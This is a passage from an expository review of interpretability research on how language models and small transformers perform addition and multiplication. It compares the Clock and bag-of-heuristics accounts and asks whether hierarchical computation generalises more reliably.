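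Bolton and colleagues looked for the same pattern in five small open models on 16,991 multiplications and did not find it. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% by chance. Missed single carries can't explain this, because they would usually change the digit by one and so flip its parity. The model may track parity separately, through either a heuristic or a circle of the kind found in addition. The effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, which were also far less accurate. In the leading digits of Qwen3.5-2B's longest answers, most errors were again off by one.

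### Reversing the numbers and replacing the digits

Another approach is to change a sum in a way that should not matter to someone who can add. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested whether models that answer A + B correctly also get B + A right. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted the pairs of numbers for which a model succeeded in one order but failed in the other. With a threshold of at least five answers out of ten, violations were common. When they required all ten answers to agree, most disappeared:

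| Model | Violations in 50,000 pairs, at least 5 of 10 | Violations in 50,000 pairs, all 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,232 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,961 | 151 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 812 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5,086 | 1,771 |

Yan and colleagues treat these violations as evidence that the models have not learned the rules of addition. But a network that computes sums with occasional random errors will often get one order right and the other wrong, because it answers them separately. Such errors would almost never produce ten successes in one order and ten failures in the other, so the stricter count is the better test. Llama 3.1 8B almost passes it, despite getting over half of the study's sums wrong. Llama 3.3 70B fails it, so something systematic must go wrong in one order, though this could be a fault in how the model reads or lines up the numbers. A bag of heuristics need not violate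 the rule, since a heuristic such as "the result is even" holds in either order.

The researchers also replaced the ten digits with arbitrary symbols and told the models which symbol stood for which digit. Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 7.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 93.4% to 9.6% for GPT-4o, and from 98.9% to 16.1% for DeepSeek-V3. This shows that the models' skill depends heavily on familiar digits, but they may still have a procedure for adding those digits. A pocket calculator has such a procedure and would also fail this test. To pass, a model has to translate every symbol, add, and translate the answer back, and it can make a mistake at any step.

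A third test measured how accuracy changed with the length of the numbers. With ordinary digits, many models did worse on numbers of four to six digits and then better again on numbers of eight to ten. Yan and colleagues argue that a consistent procedure should never become more accurate as the numbers get longer. However, Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 adds long numbers more accurately when their length is a multiple of three, apparently because its tokens hold three digits each. A general procedure working with such tokens could also be more accurate at some lengths than at others. With symbols in place of digits, accuracy was much lower but fell more steadily with length, which Yan and colleagues admit looks more like a procedure that makes more errors as the numbers get longer.

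Models trained to reason at length did better with the symbols. On the study's measure of digit-by-digit addition, Llama 3.1 8B scored 20.4% with ordinary digits and 0.1% with symbols. A version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 45.5% to 39.6%. The two models have the same design and number of weights, so the failure with symbols is not a fixed limit of this kind of network. The additional training may have taught the model a more abstract rule for addition, or to translate the symbols and keep track of the steps in writing.

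## Whether experiments can tell the two accounts apart

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B and concluded that these models add with the Clock algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the closely related Llama 3 8B and concluded that they use a bag of heuristics. Both teams traced the computation to MLPs at the last token, from about the middle layers on, and found that 1 to 2% of the neurons perform most of it. The two teams are probably describing many of the same neurons.

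### One neuron, two descriptions

Suppose a neuron fires most strongly when a sum ends in 2. For Nikankin and colleagues this is a remainder heuristic. On the Clock reading, the same neuron measures how close the sum lies to 2 on the circle of period 10:

$$\text{activity} = \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{10}(a+b-2)\right)$$

This gives 1 for sums ending in 2, 0.81 for sums ending in 1 or 3, 0.31 for sums ending in 0 or 4, and a negative number for the rest. The wave falls gradually, whereas a strict rule would be fully on for sums ending in 2 and off for all others.

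The method that assigns heuristics to neurons cannot detect this difference. About one sum in ten ends in 2, so the method takes the tenth of the questions on which the neuron is most active. If the neuron's activity follows the wave, those are the sums that end in 2, and the neuron would count as a perfect match for the rule even though it also responds to sums that end in 1 and 3.

The same problem arises in the other direction. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each important neuron in GPT-J as a combination of straight lines and waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, with 27 adjustable numbers per neuron. When they replaced the real inputs with the modelled ones, GPT-J kept about 75% of its performance. But a formula like this can also match the output of rules such as "the result is even" or "the first number is small", so a good fit does not rule out that the neurons implement such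 rules.

Some rules are harder to describe as waves. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron that fires for sums around 250. A single wave of period 100 that peaks at 250 would also peak at 50, 150 and 350, so the neuron must also use something else, perhaps the linear part of the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark only used sums up to 198, so they had little chance of noticing such neurons.

### Could both teams be right?

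The two conclusions contradict each other as stated. Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models use robust algorithms, while Kantamneni and Tegmark see evidence that models trained on general text learn complex mathematical algorithms. One of the descriptions may be wrong.

The best evidence against the bag of heuristics is that one formula, using the same four periods throughout, captures so much of what GPT-J's neurons do. There is no reason to expect unrelated rules to share those periods. The best evidence against the Clock is that the fitted neurons lose a quarter of the performance and nobody has isolated the step that combines the two numbers. The fit is much closer in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) found that keeping only the average and five Fourier components of the MLP's activity preserved the network's performance,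 while removing those five components destroyed it.

Neither team tested the other's description. Nikankin and colleagues published first, so they could comment only on Zhou and colleagues' earlier work on Fourier features. They call it "only a partial view" because other features, and heuristics that rely on the Fourier features, also contribute. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention the bag of heuristics as a competing claim but report no experiment on it.

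The most detailed evidence also comes from different models. Nikankin and colleagues examined neurons mainly in Llama 3 8B, while Kantamneni and Tegmark chose GPT-J because its MLPs are easier to interpret. When Nikankin and colleagues tested GPT-J, they used much harder additions than Kantamneni and Tegmark did. Each team could therefore be right about the cases it studied.

The models may also mix several methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow for this. They suspect that the helix for the sum matters less in Llama3.1-8B because its MLPs can multiply, and that models of other sizes may learn other algorithms. The methods might work in parallel, as the rough-size and last-digit paths seem to do in Claude 3.5 Haiku, or in sequence, with circles producing the sum in the middle layers and rules turning it into a token later.

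Experiments on small networks show why running several imperfect methods at once can improve accuracy. When Zhong and colleagues left one of their Pizza networks with a single circle, it answered 32.8% of questions correctly. With three circles it answered 91.4% correctly, because each circle made mistakes on different pairs of numbers.

The two descriptions might also concern different levels of one mechanism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. A heuristic describes what one neuron responds to, while the Clock describes what a group of neurons does together. The best example in a language model is the set of arrows that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama3.1-8B.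 For questions about clock times, the group for period 5 has six neurons, and someone who examined them separately might well describe six rules.

### When two algorithms count as one

Researchers have had a similar dispute over much simpler networks. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. They concluded that a network with ordinary attention used the Clock, while one with constant attention used the Pizza algorithm, which averages two points on a circle. If each step around the circle is an angle $w$, the average of the points for $a$ and $b$ is

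$$\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),\ \sin\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)\right]$$

The part in brackets depends only on the sum, but the factor in front depends on the difference between the numbers. That factor reappears in the score that each possible answer $c$ receives:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

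On a 12-hour dial, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both give 1. The Clock algorithm scores this answer 1 in both cases. The Pizza algorithm scores it 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 lie almost opposite each other on the dial.

The two algorithms therefore lead to different predictions, and Zhong and colleagues found that the networks differed accordingly. When they isolated single circles in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. They also measured how the scores respond to small changes in the representations of $a$ and $b$. The responses to $a$ and $b$ should be the same under the Pizza algorithm but generally differ under the Clock algorithm because of its multiplication. They were 99% similar in the network with constant attention and 33% similar in the other.

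Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this apparent separation of two mechanisms in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, which re-examined two of the same trained networks. They grouped the MLP neurons by frequency and studied each group's inputs together. In both networks these inputs formed a filled disc, as expected from adding two points on a circle, whereas the Clock would have produced a ring. The neuron groups in both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were equal or close, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of the Pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

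Their evidence concerns what enters the MLP, while Zhong and colleagues measured the network's output, so the two networks could begin in the same way and still differ later. But the result is a reason for caution about GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that it builds a helix for the sum, but they have not shown that it does so in the particular way the name "Clock" implies.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a few remainders can be enough to identify a number. For example, an even number that leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5 must end in 2. Mathematicians call a set of numbers with the same remainder a coset. The researchers report that each neuron in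 these networks fires on an approximate coset, a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and that the right answer is where these sets overlap. In networks without attention, the researchers could replace the neurons with pure waves and keep perfect accuracy.

This comes very close to describing a bag of heuristics. "Is even" and "ends in 2" are both cosets, and several rules that each leave many candidates can together pick out one answer. But the neurons in these small networks form a complete system. Equally strong neurons for all ten final digits amount to a general procedure for the last digit, whereas a model that has them only for 2, 5 and 8 has a few useful rules and will fail on other final digits. We cannot tell from a single neuron that fires for a final 2 which kind of model it is in.

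### Many explanations for one network

Even when researchers have complete access to a small network, several explanations of how it works can still fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes tiny networks trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One can compute this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". One network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly. When they interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

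They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for internal states that behaved under swapping exactly as each algorithm's intermediate values should. They found 159 perfect matches in all, with some for each algorithm. A successful patching experiment therefore does not guarantee that only one algorithm fits.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because fewer units were available for each gate. A language model is much larger but also does much more, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger. XOR also has only four possible inputs on which a wrong interpretation could fail, whereas adding two numbers below 100 has 10,000. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to language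 models, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

A high circuit faithfulness score does not solve this problem, because it only measures outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness and contrast it with explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation's intermediate states to match the network's at each layer. For (3 + 4) × 5, the explanations "7 × 5" and "15 + 20" give the same output, but only "7 × 5" matches a network that computes 7 and never computes 15 or 20. The score of 0.96 for the circuits in Llama 3 8B measures behavioural faithfulness. Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments with inserted helices come closer to testing explanatory faithfulness, because they check a specific intermediate state.

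Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a single idealised explanation, which researchers can approach. That explanation may be difficult to recognise, since several incompatible algorithms for the XOR networks passed a strict test of their intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues discuss a more modest aim, that an explanation only needs to help people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for many purposes, but two explanations can be equally useful for sums below 100 and still predict different answers to longer sums.

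### Values that a network holds but does not pass on

A network can also hold exactly the intermediate values that an algorithm calls for and not use them in the expected way. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers with ten layers to find one digit of a number in a given base. The input consists of a number $N$ below 1,000, a base $B$ from 2 to 30 and a digit position $D$, counted from 0 on the right. The answer follows from a formula:

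$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

To find the tens digit of 347 in base 10, you compute 10¹ = 10, divide 347 by 10 to get 34.7, round down to 34, and take the remainder after dividing by 10, which is 4. If the hierarchical account is right, we would expect a network to compute intermediate results like these. Three networks, trained from different random starting points, averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that were not in their training data.

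Results from linear probes seemed to confirm that the networks follow the formula. $D$ comes last in the question, so its position can receive information about all three inputs. Probes at that position recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly at the first layer, with an $R^2$ of 1.00, where 1 means perfect prediction. They recovered the quotient, before and after rounding, at layer 2 with an $R^2$ of 0.96. The final answer became readable late in the network, at the positions that produce the output. A linear prediction from the raw inputs reached an $R^2$ of only 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotients.

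Probes could also recover much of this information from untrained networks, which was already one reason for doubt. A network's random initial weights mix the inputs in many ways, and some of these mixtures happen to be useful to a probe.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions use, first by stopping those positions from reading the position of $D$ at certain layers. Accuracy barely changed when they blocked layers 4 to 9, but it fell to 73% when they blocked layers 0 and 1, and to 32% when they blocked all layers. The important information therefore passes early, which would be surprising if the output mainly needed the quotient at its most readable.

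A swap gave clearer evidence. The researchers replaced what the output positions read from the position of $D$ with what they would read there for a different question, and left everything else unchanged. If that position passes on the quotient, a different $N$ or $B$ should change the answer, since the quotient depends on both. But when the other question had a different $N$ or a different $B$, the networks still gave the original answer 100% of the time. When it had a different $D$, they gave the other question's answer 99.84% of the time. So the position of $D$ held the quotient, but the output positions used it only to determine which digit to report.

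The researchers also searched for a small set of attention routes that could do the task. The set they found used about a fifth of the connections and reached 93.4% accuracy. Within this set, information about $N$, $B$ and $D$ mostly travelled to the output separately and was combined only there.

This is strong evidence against one version of the hierarchical account for these networks, in which the quotient forms at the position of $D$ and then moves to the output. The networks might still compute a quotient at the output positions, and Darade and Thorat say they did not analyze that last computation. They also did not find a bag of heuristics. The study matters most for results based only on probes, such as the carries that Yan read from Llama3-8B-Instruct. By contrast, when Feucht and colleagues changed the intermediate sum in Llama as it answered questions about months, the month in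 its answer changed too.

### Predictions that differ

The same approach could test whether a language model computes a sum before its late neurons act. In GPT-J, the state at the last token contains helices for both numbers and for their sum. While the model processes 47 + 85, a researcher could change only the helix for the sum, from 132 to 157, at around layer 19. The model should then answer 157 if its late neurons build the answer from a sum it has already computed, but still answer 132 if they respond to features of 47 and 85 themselves. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a similar experiment, in which they replaced the whole state at the last token with a helix for the sum. But that also removed the helices for the two numbers, so the neurons there could respond only to the sum. The main practical difficulty is that the three helices may overlap, in which case changing one would disturb the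 others.

An answer of 157 would show that the late neurons read a sum, but not how the middle layers produced it. One could test this by switching off the neurons that fire for results ending in 2 and comparing the damage for each final digit.

Suppose a model has ten such neurons, one for each final digit. If they are separate rules, switching off the neuron for 2 removes the only rule that picks out a final 2, and sums with other endings are unaffected. Now suppose instead that the neurons follow the wave described earlier, stay silent where it is negative, and each add an arrow pointing to their own digit. For a sum that ends in 2, the combined arrow gets shorter but still points to 2, because the neurons for 1 and 3 balance each other. For a sum that ends in 1, the neurons for 0 and 2 used to balance each other, so the arrow now swings towards 0. The table shows how much of its lead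 over the closest wrong digit the correct digit would lose:

| Last digit of the sum | Separate rules | Arrows on a circle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 40% |
| 1 or 3 | 0% | 85% |
| 0 or 4 | 0% | 40% |
| 5 to 9 | 0% | 0% |

Nikankin and colleagues ran nearly this experiment, but they compared the questions that a rule covers with all the others together. Under both accounts, the covered questions lose more in that comparison. Even with arrows on a circle, sums that end in 2 lose 40% of their lead, while the others lose 28% on average. Only a breakdown by final digit shows that, in the circle case, sums ending in a digit next to 2 lose the most.

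In a real model, circles of other periods also help to determine the last digit, so accuracy might hardly change. The researcher should therefore measure the scores of the possible answers and not just count mistakes. Testing layer by layer would also be useful. If circles produce the sum and separate rules then turn it into a token, performance should drop most on sums ending in 1 and 3 when the neurons come from the middle layers, and on sums ending in 2 when they come from the last layers.

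## The case that hierarchical organisation generalises more reliably

The case for trusting a network that does arithmetic hierarchically depends on new questions consisting of the same small steps as old ones. If they do, a method that builds answers from those steps should work on the new questions too.

### The argument and its premises

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, put the idea in terms of software. A network that handles complex tasks by combining small mechanisms can generalise reliably, they argue, much as "a small valid program is guaranteed to work on arbitrary inputs". The argument has four premises:

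1. A hierarchically organised network answers a question by solving smaller problems and combining their results.
2. There are far fewer small problems than whole questions, so training covers each small problem many times.
3. The network uses the same components for a small problem wherever it comes up, so what it learns in one place works everywhere.
4. A new question combines familiar small problems in a new way, and the network can do the combining.

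If all four hold, the network should answer new questions about as reliably as familiar ones, which we can't assume of a network that relies on pattern matching.

### Two hundred entries instead of a million sums

We can check premise 2 by counting. The numbers from 0 to 999 form a million ordered pairs. In column addition, the result at each place depends only on the two digits and whether there is an incoming carry, so a table needs 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries, each giving the digit to write and the carry to pass on. For 4 and 8 with an incoming carry, the entry is "write 3, carry 1".

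Suppose training includes 10,000 of the million sums, chosen at random. A network that stores whole sums has been trained on 1% of them. But 10,000 sums have 30,000 columns, counting leading zeros, so each of the 200 entries comes up 150 times on average. Entries without a carry come up about 205 times each and entries with a carry about 95 times, because the units column never receives a carry. Numbers of up to six digits form a trillion pairs, but the table still has 200 entries.

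Premise 3 is harder to establish. A network might learn a separate table for each column instead of sharing one. It would need 100 entries for the units and 200 each for the tens and hundreds, or 500 in all. The same 10,000 sums would cover them, with the rarest coming up about 45 times. Such a network could add any two three-digit numbers as well as a network with one shared table, but it would have no entries for adding two digits in the thousands column, so only longer numbers would reveal the difference. Llama 3 8B may be closer to having separate tables, since Baeumel and colleagues found different circuits for its units, tens and hundreds.

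The count also makes pattern matching look worse than it is, because it compares column addition with memorising whole sums. Heuristics come up often in training too, and some, such as "the result ends in 2", apply to numbers of any length.

### Mitchell's case for compressed models

Melanie Mitchell makes a related argument about how AI systems represent the world. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she describes older systems that did well on their tests by using heuristics specific to their training data. One network rated skin lesions as more likely to be malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often with malignant lesions in its training photographs. Another played the video game Breakout skilfully until researchers moved the paddle up or down a few pixels.

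Mitchell contrasts such heuristics with world models, which she defines as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work". She borrows a scale of models from Jacob Andreas of MIT. A look-up table, which can only return stored answers, is at the bottom. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a full simulator can calculate how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. A list of a million stored sums is a look-up table, so it belongs at the bottom.

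In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell applies the contrast to a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network represents the state of the board, and changing that representation changes its predictions. But a group of student researchers found that it seems to compute the board state from many local rules, some of which contradict one another. Mitchell thinks such a collection of rules could not easily adapt to a larger board. She suggests that large networks can store enough heuristics to look as if they have a compressed model until a situation is sufficiently new, and mentions arithmetic and route planning as other likely cases. She grants that current language models are much less brittle than the older systems.

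Her argument supports compression, and hierarchy is only one way to compress. The 200-entry table is a compressed description of a million sums, but so is the Clock algorithm, which has hardly any hierarchy.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the kind of evidence Mitchell has in mind. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan taxi rides. The networks chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' routes, it included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Performance also broke down when they forced the networks to take detours. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* argues that a network with a consistent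 map could easily have found a way round. However, Vafa and colleagues inferred the faulty map from the networks' behaviour. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) instead altered the internal states of one such network and concluded that its map is accurate but that it sometimes loses track of its location.

### Structure that appears along with generalisation

Studies of small networks trained on arithmetic come closer to testing the argument. Their value depends on whether the researchers changed a network's organisation or only observed it, and on how much the test questions differed from the training questions.

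Nanda and colleagues tracked their network as it learned to add modulo 113. At each stage, they removed the five frequencies that the finished network uses and measured the effect on sums it had trained on. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network did not depend on these frequencies, so it was memorising answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing them did more and more harm, so the network was switching to circles even for sums it had already memorised. It still did badly on new sums until between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when its performance on them suddenly improved as it lost the memorised answers.

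The researchers attribute that loss to weight decay, which keeps shrinking a network's weights during training. Adding on circles takes smaller weights than storing thousands of answers, so once the networks could add this way, weight decay favoured that method. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar constraint did not show the sudden improvement.

This is good evidence that the structured method produced the generalisation. When the researchers kept only the five frequencies, the network's error began to fall before the full network got any better at new sums. However, they manipulated the organisation only indirectly, by varying the weight decay that encouraged it. The comparison is also between the Clock and memorised answers, so we can learn little from it about hierarchy or about how a bag of heuristics would have done. The new sums were also not very different from the training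 sums, since all 113 numbers appeared in training, each about 34 times as the first number and 34 times as the second.

Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, looked for a similar link in a hierarchical task that does not involve arithmetic. The training sequences came from an artificial grammar that expands one symbol into several, then expands each of those, and so on. Liu scored each layer of a transformer by how much its attention depended on a symbol's place in this hierarchy, and called this score specialisation.

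Averaged over layers, specialisation rose from about 0.1 to between 0.5 and 0.6 in the first 5,000 training steps, while the networks were learning to reproduce their training sequences. The networks could handle new combinations of rules only after 15,000 steps, and by then average specialisation was roughly level in one kind of network and falling slightly in the other. Liu interprets the fall as a sign that the work was becoming concentrated in a single layer. That may be right, but the scores are weak evidence for a link between specialisation and handling new combinations if rising, level and falling scores all count in its favour.

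Liu only observed specialisation, and accepts that interventions would be needed to show whether specialised layers cause generalisation. The hardest test sequences combined familiar rules in new ways or changed how often certain symbols occurred, so they went somewhat beyond the training data but required no new rules.

### One adding component for numbers and letters

Premise 3 is that a network reuses its components, and Exoo and colleagues found a clear case of this. They trained a two-layer transformer on short sequences that assign numbers to letters and end with a sum to compute modulo 59. For example, the answer to "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?" is 36. The sums involved two numbers, a letter and a number, or two letters.

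The network finds the values of the letters before it adds. In the first layer, attention attaches each letter's name to the number assigned to it and copies the names of the letters in the sum to the "=" sign. In the second layer, attention uses those names to fetch the right numbers. The MLP then adds them, using waves like those in other networks that learn modular addition. Just before the MLP, the network's state is nearly the same for b + 4 with b = 3 as for plain 3 + 4. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the adding component and gave it pairs of numbers directly, it added 99.94% of all pairs correctly.

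This is a hierarchy in the relevant sense, because the network first finds a value and then uses it in a sum. It also generalised well to questions it hadn't been trained on. The researchers left about 30% of the number pairs out of training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 with c = 1. The network correctly answered 99.4% of questions using the missing pairs. The researchers also kept certain letters out of certain positions in the sum during training, and the network correctly answered 99.6% of questions with letters in new positions.

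The order of learning shows that a reusable component is no help until the rest of the network sends it the right inputs, which is why so much depends on premise 4. The network could add plain numbers almost perfectly after about 5,000 training steps, and it learned to fetch the values of most letters soon afterwards. But until about step 14,500 it failed completely when the letter b came second in a sum, where it never appeared in training. The network's attention did not reliably pick out b there, so the correct number never reached the MLP. Once that changed, the existing adding component could handle these questions too.

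Exoo and colleagues varied the training data but not the network's organisation, so their evidence that reuse explains the generalisation comes from analysing the trained network's internal workings. The test questions used the same 59 numbers, 12 letters and sequence length as the training questions. The network reuses its adding component for different forms of question, as Llama3.1-8B does with sums, months and hours, but not for different columns of a number. The result therefore doesn't show that the network could add longer numbers than those it was trained on.

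### Training a network to keep partial products

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) came closer to manipulating a network's organisation. They trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers written in reverse digit order, units first.

For each digit of the answer, the network needs a running value, which combines the relevant products of single digits with the carry from the previous place. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the units, the running value $\hat{c}_k$ and the answer's digit $c_k$ are

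$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10$$

For 23 × 47, the units give 3 × 7 = 21, so the last digit is 1 and the carry is 2. The tens give 2 × 7 + 3 × 4 + 2 = 28, so the next digit is 8 and the carry is again 2. The hundreds give 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, so the answer is 1081.

The researchers trained networks with the same design, two layers with four attention heads each, in three ways. One saw only questions and answers. Another also saw the written steps of long multiplication at first, but the researchers removed a few more of these steps on each pass through the data until none were left. The third saw no written steps but had an additional training goal, which was to make the running value readable from two of its attention heads. All three had to answer the test questions without writing any steps:

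| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | under 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 100% |
| Questions and answers, plus the running value | 99% |

The failing network got about 81% of individual digits right, and it learned the first and last digits of the answer early, much as Dziri and colleagues found in larger models. But it never learned the four digits from the thousands to the millions, most of which depend on many products. A twelve-layer network failed in the same way.

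The network trained on disappearing steps was organised differently. In its first layer, attention heads picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at various positions in the sequence. In the second layer, attention collected the products needed for the next digit of the answer. Probes could read the running value from this network far more accurately than from the failing one. The network trained to predict the running value developed a similar pattern, along with a head that attended to all the necessary digits at once.

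The successful networks had the same architecture as the failing ones and differed only in how the researchers trained them, so architecture can't explain the failures. The UChicago Data Science Institute gives the same accuracy figures in its summary of the study, but says that the failing networks lacked an architecture for storing and retrieving intermediate results.

The study is the best evidence among these for a causal link, because a change in training changed both the organisation and the accuracy. The third network is especially informative, since its extra goal directly rewarded it for holding an intermediate result. But that goal also gave it information the failing network didn't get, which might have helped in other ways. Bai and colleagues relied mainly on probes, attention patterns and the effects of changing digits in the question, and did not change a stored product to see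 whether the answer changed to match. They also cite a model with two billion weights that reached 95% accuracy after ordinary training on multiplication, so ordinary training may not always fail.

The test questions were 1,000 new multiplications of the same size as those in training. This was a strong test because the 80,800 training examples covered only about 0.1% of the 81 million possible questions. A network could manage with so few because, as counted for premise 2, there are only 100 products of two digits and each question uses 16 of them, so each product came up about 13,000 times on average. But the failing network had the same examples, so frequent practice with these products is not enough if the network doesn't learn to use them as parts of the larger multiplication. The study doesn't show whether the successful networks could multiply five-digit numbers.

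### Questions longer than any in training

Longer inputs test premise 3 more directly, because a network can handle them only if what it learned at familiar positions also works at new ones. Hupkes and colleagues' GRUs, which seemed to keep a running total, passed a mild version of this test, with errors that grew slowly as the inputs got longer.

In *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, Li and McClelland (2022) trained transformers to sort lists of 5 to 25 items by shape, then colour, then texture, and tested them on lists of 26 to 50. In two-layer networks, the first layer attended to items of the same shape and the second picked out the next item. These networks made few errors on the longer lists, although the share of lists they got completely right fell as length increased. One-layer networks learned which items usually come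 first or last but could not sort the middle.

Li and McClelland varied the number of layers, and only the deeper networks developed the two-stage method. But generalising to longer lists also depended on how the network represented order. Transformers usually mark each item with its position, so the 40th position is unfamiliar to a network trained on only 25 positions. Li and McClelland gave the items random labels from 1 to 50, in increasing order, so that the network had seen every label in training. Two-layer networks with ordinary position markers did worse on both short and long lists, so a second layer alone was not enough for the method to generalise to longer lists.

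Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, guarantees reuse by building it into a network. To multiply two binary numbers, Wei arranges the products of their digits in a grid. The network repeatedly updates every cell with the same small rule, which depends only on the cell and its immediate neighbours, until the grid stops changing. The values move diagonally into one column, where each cell keeps a 0 or a 1 and passes any carry to the next.

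For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the grid starts with one 1 in the units column, two in the twos and one in the fours. The two 1s in the twos column become a 0, with a 1 carried into the fours. The fours column now has two 1s, so it also becomes a 0, with a 1 carried into the eights. The result is 1001, or 9.

Wei's network has only 321 adjustable weights. After training on numbers of two to six binary digits, it answered every test question correctly, up to 4,096 digits, 683 times the longest length in training. The tests used 50 random pairs at each length above 16 digits. After each step, the network rounds every cell to a whole number, so small errors don't build up.

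Wei also tried five other designs on the same grid, including transformers. All five learned to predict a single step perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat the step on grids larger than those in training. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention spreading differently over a larger grid, which makes the learned rule change with the size of the problem. The models therefore satisfied premise 2, since they computed each small step correctly at the training sizes, but not premise 3, which requires that the step be reusable at other sizes.

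Wei therefore manipulated the organisation by comparing a design that enforces reuse with designs that have to learn it, and tested much further beyond training than any of the other studies. However, the network had to learn only how to move values and carry, because the grid already contained the products of the digits and training showed the correct next step from every stage of the calculation. A language model has no such grid, and nothing guarantees that it will treat every column alike.

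## Why that case is contested

Two networks that give the same answers to the same questions are equally reliable on those questions, however they work inside. For example, a researcher could test a network on every ordered pair of whole numbers below 1,000, since there are only a million. If a network that carries digits and a network that combines heuristics both got every sum right, a user who only needed those sums would have no reason to prefer either. Hierarchical organisation can therefore be a reason for trust only on questions that nobody has tested.

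Networks that do equally well on familiar questions can differ greatly on others. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained transformers to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 60. Some networks stayed accurate on much longer numbers than they were trained on, while others with similar accuracy at the training lengths failed on numbers only slightly longer. The networks had the same design and differed only in random details of training, such as their initial weights. Something inside them evidently affected how well they handled longer numbers, though Kuo and colleagues did not examine whether it was a hierarchy.

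The objection also affects which tests are worth running. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, used a simple program that collects the digit-and-carry rules in a set of training sums and applies them to new sums. When the new sums were a random fifth of all two-digit sums, the program got every one right, because the other four fifths contain every rule. It got none right when the new sums had pairs of units digits that were missing from the training sums. A high score on randomly chosen new sums is therefore weak evidence about sums that differ from the training sums in more demanding ways.

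### Errors that build up

Adding two 20-digit numbers in columns takes 20 steps. If a network gets each step right 99% of the time, makes its errors independently and never corrects one, it gets the right answer about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). A method with many steps has many chances to fail, so a hierarchy could make a network less reliable.

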